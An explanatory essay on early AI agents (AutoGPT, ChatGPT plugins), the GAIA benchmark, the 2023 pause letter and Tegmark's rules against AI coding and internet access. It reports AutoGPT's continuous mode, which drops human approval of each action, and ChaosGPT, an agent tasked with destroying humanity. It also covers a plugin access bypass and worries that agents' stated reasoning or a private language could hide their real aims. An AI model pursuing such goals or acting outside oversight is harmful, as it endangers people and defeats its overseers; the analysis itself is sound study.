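AutoGPT could do more from the start. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh who ran a company called Significant Gravitas, uploaded it on 30 March. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) describes how, at each step, the model writes its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of that plan, and then chooses a command. The program carries out the command, stores the result in memory and asks the model for the next step. Digital Trends reported an example in which a user asked AutoGPT to develop an online shop. It began by searching the web for business ideas and saved what it found to files.

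Early instructions for *Auto-GPT* list web searches, access to popular websites and file storage among its features, but not running code. By mid-April, Kahn was reporting that such agents could write and run programs, and that several people had used them to develop and debug software. *DANA* (2024) describes a later version of AutoGPT that wrote and ran Python code to get information and handle files.

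By default, the user had to approve each action AutoGPT took. A "continuous mode" removed this step, and the instructions warned that it was "potentially dangerous" and might do things the user would not normally authorise. The program ran on the user's own computer. Where security mattered, the instructions recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps programs away from the real one's files, but the user had to set it up. Early settings files limited AutoGPT's file operations to one folder, but the user could change this.

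OpenAI had built its restrictions into the software around ChatGPT, not into GPT-4, so the firewall, the GET-only browser and the confirmation step did not apply to API customers. AutoGPT had a mode that ran on the older GPT-3.5 for customers who could not yet use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 access could combine abilities that OpenAI had kept separate in ChatGPT, such as reading strangers' web pages and running code on a machine with internet access. OpenAI had reviewed Codex applications individually in 2021, but these customers could download a free program and start it the same day.

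The company still had some control, because every step of the loop was a paid request to its servers and it could close a user's account. That control depended on GPT-4 being much better than the models people could run themselves. Nathan Benaich, an investor who spoke to Kahn, thought free models might eventually be good enough to replace GPT-4.

### How well the agents worked

The agents of 2023 worked badly and often got stuck in loops, repeating steps without progress. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) attributed this to AutoGPT's reliance on long chains of thoughts and its inability to notice when it was stuck or off task. Small error rates also compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish a ten-step task about 35% of the time.

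GAIA, the test by Mialon and colleagues at Meta, AutoGPT itself and the AI company Hugging Face, has 466 questions that are simple for people but require several steps, often on the web. Each has one short answer. An easy question asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. It asks which member of the astronaut group that the smaller-looking one belonged to had spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes.

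| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Average time at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 11 seconds |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 39 seconds |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 minutes |

At level 2, where people typically needed five to ten steps, AutoGPT answered one question out of 245. GPT-4 did better there without tools, mostly by remembering facts. Tools clearly helped when a person chose them. In the plugin tests, Mialon and colleagues chose the tools by hand for every question, and they treated the scores as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with better automatic selection. AutoGPT had to choose its own tools, and they suspected that its poor results were partly due to the way it used GPT-4's API, so the figures may understate what a better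 agent loop could have done with the same model.

GAIA measures whether an assistant finds the right answer, not whether it does damage along the way. Its questions never require posting, booking or uploading anything, because the researchers did not want to spam real websites. AutoGPT's low scores are good evidence that it could not carry out an elaborate plan, harmful or otherwise. They are much weaker evidence about simple accidents, like deleting the wrong file, which take only one bad step.

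GAIA scores rose quickly. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of the benchmark's 165 public questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that by 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, which reuses the name Codex, had built-in commands for running in loops. It also reports that developers had added the stopping rules, checks and spending limits that AutoGPT lacked.

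## The pause letter, the charge of broken rules, and the replies

The best-known protest against AI companies in 2023 was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and Max Tegmark is its president. The letter appeared within days of ChatGPT plugins and AutoGPT, but it is dated 22 March, the day before OpenAI announced plugins, so it was not a response to that announcement.

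The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories feared machine-made propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". The letter does not discuss coding, web access or tools. The institute objected to a race towards ever-larger models and wanted companies to keep working to make their existing ones safer and more accurate.

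Fortune covered the letter on 29 March, when it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Many readers will therefore have heard of the plugins before the letter. Despite its date, the letter may not have been final before the launch. According to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023), Altman said that an earlier version included an accusation that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which isn't in the published text. If the institute was still editing after 23 March, it chose not to add anything about plugins.

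Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, clarified that the pause would not apply to the use of systems already on the market. The institute suggested using the amount of training computation to judge whether a new model was more powerful than GPT-4. Connecting GPT-4 to a browser or a code sandbox needs no large new training run, so the pause would not stop a company from doing it. The institute also said its staff had written the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other experts. Most signatories saw it only when asked to sign, and some disagreed with parts of it.

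Plugins first came up in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief of 12 April, where the institute treated them as a problem of legal liability. If ChatGPT misread a request and a travel plugin booked a flight that the user couldn't cancel, the user, the travel company and OpenAI could each blame one of the others. The institute wanted developers of general-purpose AI to be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence. It also wanted victims to be able to claim from both the developer and the company deploying the system, if the developer had authorised the deployment. Such a law would have made plugin mistakes more expensive for OpenAI, but it would not have stopped the company from releasing plugins.

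### Tegmark's list

Tegmark, speaking for himself, accused the industry of crossing established lines in a podcast episode that Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and interviewer, released on 13 April (Fridman, 2023). In a clip from the episode, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Fridman put to him OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment and added that developers could stop once they saw signs of human-level intelligence.

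Tegmark answered that safety researchers had been warning for years about two especially dangerous steps. One was teaching AI to write code, because this is the first step towards recursive self-improvement. The other was connecting it to the internet, where it could download things and talk to people. "Oops, we've done that," he said of the first, and much the same of the second. He also credited Russell with warning never to teach AI about human psychology, because it could learn to manipulate people. He thought social media companies' recommendation algorithms had already learned to do this.

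Tegmark's list had changed by 25 April, when TIME published his essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), which gave four rules for powerful AI. The list no longer had a separate rule about psychology, but Tegmark now cited manipulation as part of the reason for keeping AI offline.

| Rule | Tegmark's reason | Examples by April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't teach it to code | Coding makes recursive self-improvement easier | OpenAI's Codex |
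| Don't connect it to the internet | It should learn only what it needs to help people, not how to manipulate them or gain power | WebGPT, Bing Chat, ChatGPT's browsing plugin |
| Don't give it a public API | Malicious people could build it into their own programs | OpenAI's API, which AutoGPT used |
| Don't start an arms race | Competitors will put speed before safety | Google and Microsoft hurrying to match or adopt ChatGPT |

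Tegmark concluded that the industry had violated all four rules and so had shown that it could not regulate itself. He believed that the heads of the companies meant well, but that commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for them to slow down and that no company could pause alone.

As the examples show, companies had done all four things, but it is more doubtful that they had done them with "powerful AI". Tegmark told Fridman that GPT-4 did not terrify him. He called it a baby technology and expected later, far stronger systems to adopt its ideas. His complaint makes most sense as one about habits, since developers who routinely connect every model to the internet will probably do the same with the first dangerous one.

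### Had anyone agreed to the rules?

Tegmark presented his list as a summary of "conventional past wisdom", which is a weaker claim than saying that companies had broken an agreement. The most likely candidate for such an agreement is the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in California in 2017. The organisers surveyed the participants, had small groups revise the drafts, and surveyed everyone again. The institute kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

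None of the principles mentions writing code, internet access or public APIs. The 22nd comes closest. It calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively, but it doesn't forbid them, and it would hardly apply to Codex, which OpenAI designed to help programmers. Tegmark's fourth rule has more support in the principles. The fifth calls on developers to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety, although the only one that mentions an arms race is about autonomous weapons.

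Specialists also did not treat the rule about the internet as settled. When Christiano defended WebGPT in 2022, he asked Habryka for a link to anyone who had argued that keeping AI off the internet was useful, and said such an argument might change his mind. Habryka mentioned a conversation he remembered and a post about AIs seizing control of their own data centres. Some researchers clearly worried about access, but Christiano, one of the best-known people in the field, did not know of a standard case for restricting it.

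Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, discussed the plugins launch in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*. One reader's explanation was that Yudkowsky had persuaded the optimists that a box would not hold a superintelligent AI, and they had concluded that they needn't bother with one. The reader said safety researchers were now complaining that companies had neglected a precaution that "no one ever said" they had to take. Another reader recalled proposing to train an AI on data without any information about humans or computers, and to study it in a sandbox. By this reader's account, safety researchers replied that this would not contain the most capable systems, but found the idea more reasonable a few months later, after seeing what companies were doing.

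These are forum users' recollections, but they fit a joke of Yudkowsky's that Tegmark retold to Fridman. In the joke, people used to call Yudkowsky stupid for worrying, because developers would obviously keep a strong AI in a box and never connect it to the internet. The rule was partly a reassurance that sceptics had given to worried people. Companies broke no promise by ignoring it, but anyone who had relied on it had good reason to reconsider. OpenAI's WebGPT paper had come closest to a commitment, with its rule about the burden of proof.

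### Plugins and ChaosGPT

Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI had taken enough care. He reported that anyone could reveal more than 80 unreleased plugins by removing one parameter from a request, and could then use them because only the user's software checked for permission. He was also uneasy about Zapier, which links a person's accounts and so could give ChatGPT access to a lot of private information. He read OpenAI's account of its red-teaming as an admission that the testers had found plenty of problems while "checking for the wrong kind of problem".

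But he also thought that much of the danger existed before the plugins. Developers could already use the API to put GPT-4 into their own programs and run it in loops. He argued that plugins added to the risk mainly by making this easier, so that people who couldn't program would do it and more developers would build tools for them. Plugins could also get everyone into bad habits. And OpenAI could train its model to use plugins well, which an outside developer could not easily do. Wolfram, which made one of the first plugins, wrote that ChatGPT had learned when to use the plugin.

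AutoGPT soon showed what people might do with API access. Someone gave it the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. Its plan included finding the most destructive weapons, but it got nowhere. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, acknowledged in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that such agents worked poorly, but regarded them as a step towards dangerous AI because they reduced human oversight.

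Readers of the forum LessWrong drew opposite lessons from ChaosGPT's failure. In the replies to *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, one wrote of having imagined complicated ways for an AI to develop harmful goals, when in fact somebody would simply type one in. Another became less worried after seeing the "laughably bad planning". Both could be right, because ChaosGPT showed that someone will give an agent a terrible goal as soon as it is possible, and that GPT-4 in a loop could not carry one out. Tests of the model alone would not reveal that someone will supply such a goal.

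Seth Herd, who wrote the post they were answering, found ChaosGPT "bone-chilling" but thought that such agents might make important parts of alignment easier. They take their goals and write out their reasoning in English, so a person can read what an agent is trying to do. Herd wrote that this could fail if an agent misinterpreted its goal, lost sight of it among the smaller tasks it set itself, or changed its behaviour after further training. One reader objected that agents might come to use a private language because it was more efficient. Herd later found that progress had been slower than he expected. He now thought the greatest advantage of these agents was that developers train language models to follow instructions as people intend them.

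The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini went further in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, arguing that agents built on language models lower the overall danger because they store their goals in a form people can read and therefore behave predictably. AutoGPT did keep its goals and plans in plain text, but a neural network still chose each step, and the reasons it wrote down need not be the real causes of its choices. Reading an agent's notes is a useful check as long as they accurately describe what drives its behavior.

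Mowshowitz made a different case for welcoming AutoGPT. In *On AutoGPT* he warned of an "agent overhang", in which companies build ever more capable models that only answer questions, until somebody adds a simple loop and the world suddenly has to deal with highly capable agents. He preferred to get weak agents first, so that people could see small failures and correct their mistakes. His argument assumes that people will turn models into agents and that there is "no way to stop that", which he thought the rush to build AutoGPT had already proved. He also predicted that prompt injection would be a major problem and that many people who let an agent read their email would regret it.

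### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI had given its reasons for plugins in the launch announcement, before Tegmark made his charge. A model without tools can draw only on its training data, which may be out of date and contains nothing about a particular user's files. OpenAI argued that plugins would help with this and reduce invented facts, and that users could check ChatGPT's answers because it would cite its sources. The company also hoped that models doing research in steps people could follow would help with alignment. It admitted that plugins might help fraudsters and that a model might take "mistaken or misaligned actions" in new areas.

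The argument that checkable sources make models safer has merit, although the WebGPT team had already found that people reward references that look convincing whether or not they are representative. Citations let a user check a source before relying on it, but they don't help with actions such as sending an email, which the user can't take back once a plugin has done it.

OpenAI also said that users had been asking for plugins ever since it launched ChatGPT. This seems to have been truer of browsing and Code Interpreter than of third-party plugins. Willison passed on an explanation from the writer Matt Rickard, who observed that people who know what they want can usually get it with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer a chatbot towards it. Willison himself found browsing and Code Interpreter the most useful, and these were the two tools that came closest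 to breaking Tegmark's first two rules.

OpenAI also said in the announcement that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. This was close to claiming that tool use was inevitable, though OpenAI did not go as far as Mowshowitz later did. The defence is weaker than it looks, because many of those developers were using OpenAI's own API, and the company could have changed its terms. But someone had leaked Meta's language model LLaMA in early March, and programmers soon connected it to ChatGPT's plugins too. OpenAI could have slowed the spread of tool use for as long as its models were clearly the best.

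Altman responded to the pause letter at an MIT event on 13 April, the day Fridman released his interview with Tegmark. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time". But it was doing other things "on top of GPT-4", and he thought these had "all sorts of safety issues that are important to address" which the letter had left out. BigDATAwire noted that he did not say what these things were. In *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), the technology site The Decoder made the plausible guess that he meant plugins.

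Whatever Altman had in mind, his criticism of the letter was sound. In May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months. Meanwhile the company opened its plugins to all paying subscribers. OpenAI could therefore hold off on training GPT-5 for the six months the institute had asked for and still give GPT-4 far more access to the world. In criticizing the letter, Altman also conceded to the critics that a model can become more dangerous without becoming larger.

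### Does teaching AI to code lead to self-improvement?

Tegmark's first rule depends on an argument about speed. He wrote in TIME that people have always used existing technology to build better technology, but people took part in every round. As AI takes over more of the work, a round that used to take years might take weeks or hours. Some researchers had objected that large language models were unlikely to improve themselves quickly, since each new one needs an enormous training run. Tegmark replied that an AI need not keep its own design, just as humans became far more capable by inventing printing, universities and computers, without growing larger brains. An AI capable of research could look for better designs, and he was sure they existed because Einstein's brain had outperformed GPT-4 at physics with much less data and about 12 watts of power.

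He added that people had already asked GPT-4 to make self-improving AI, and linked to a news story about ChaosGPT. The example doesn't support his point, because ChaosGPT was built on AutoGPT, which saved notes and wrote itself new prompts but didn't change GPT-4's parameters.

The process Tegmark described requires writing code, but a researcher also has to think of a good idea, choose the right experiments and judge the results honestly. Codex had helped choose the training problems for Codex-S, although people had designed the whole procedure.

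Tegmark did not expect language models to do all of this by themselves, and he told Fridman that the systems he feared would look nothing like them. He worried that an AI, or people using it, would work out how to make much better technology with it. By that reasoning, an assistant that only speeds up human programmers is already a first step. This makes the rule easier to justify but much harder to keep, because it would forbid an ordinary product like Copilot as well as an AI that redesigns itself.
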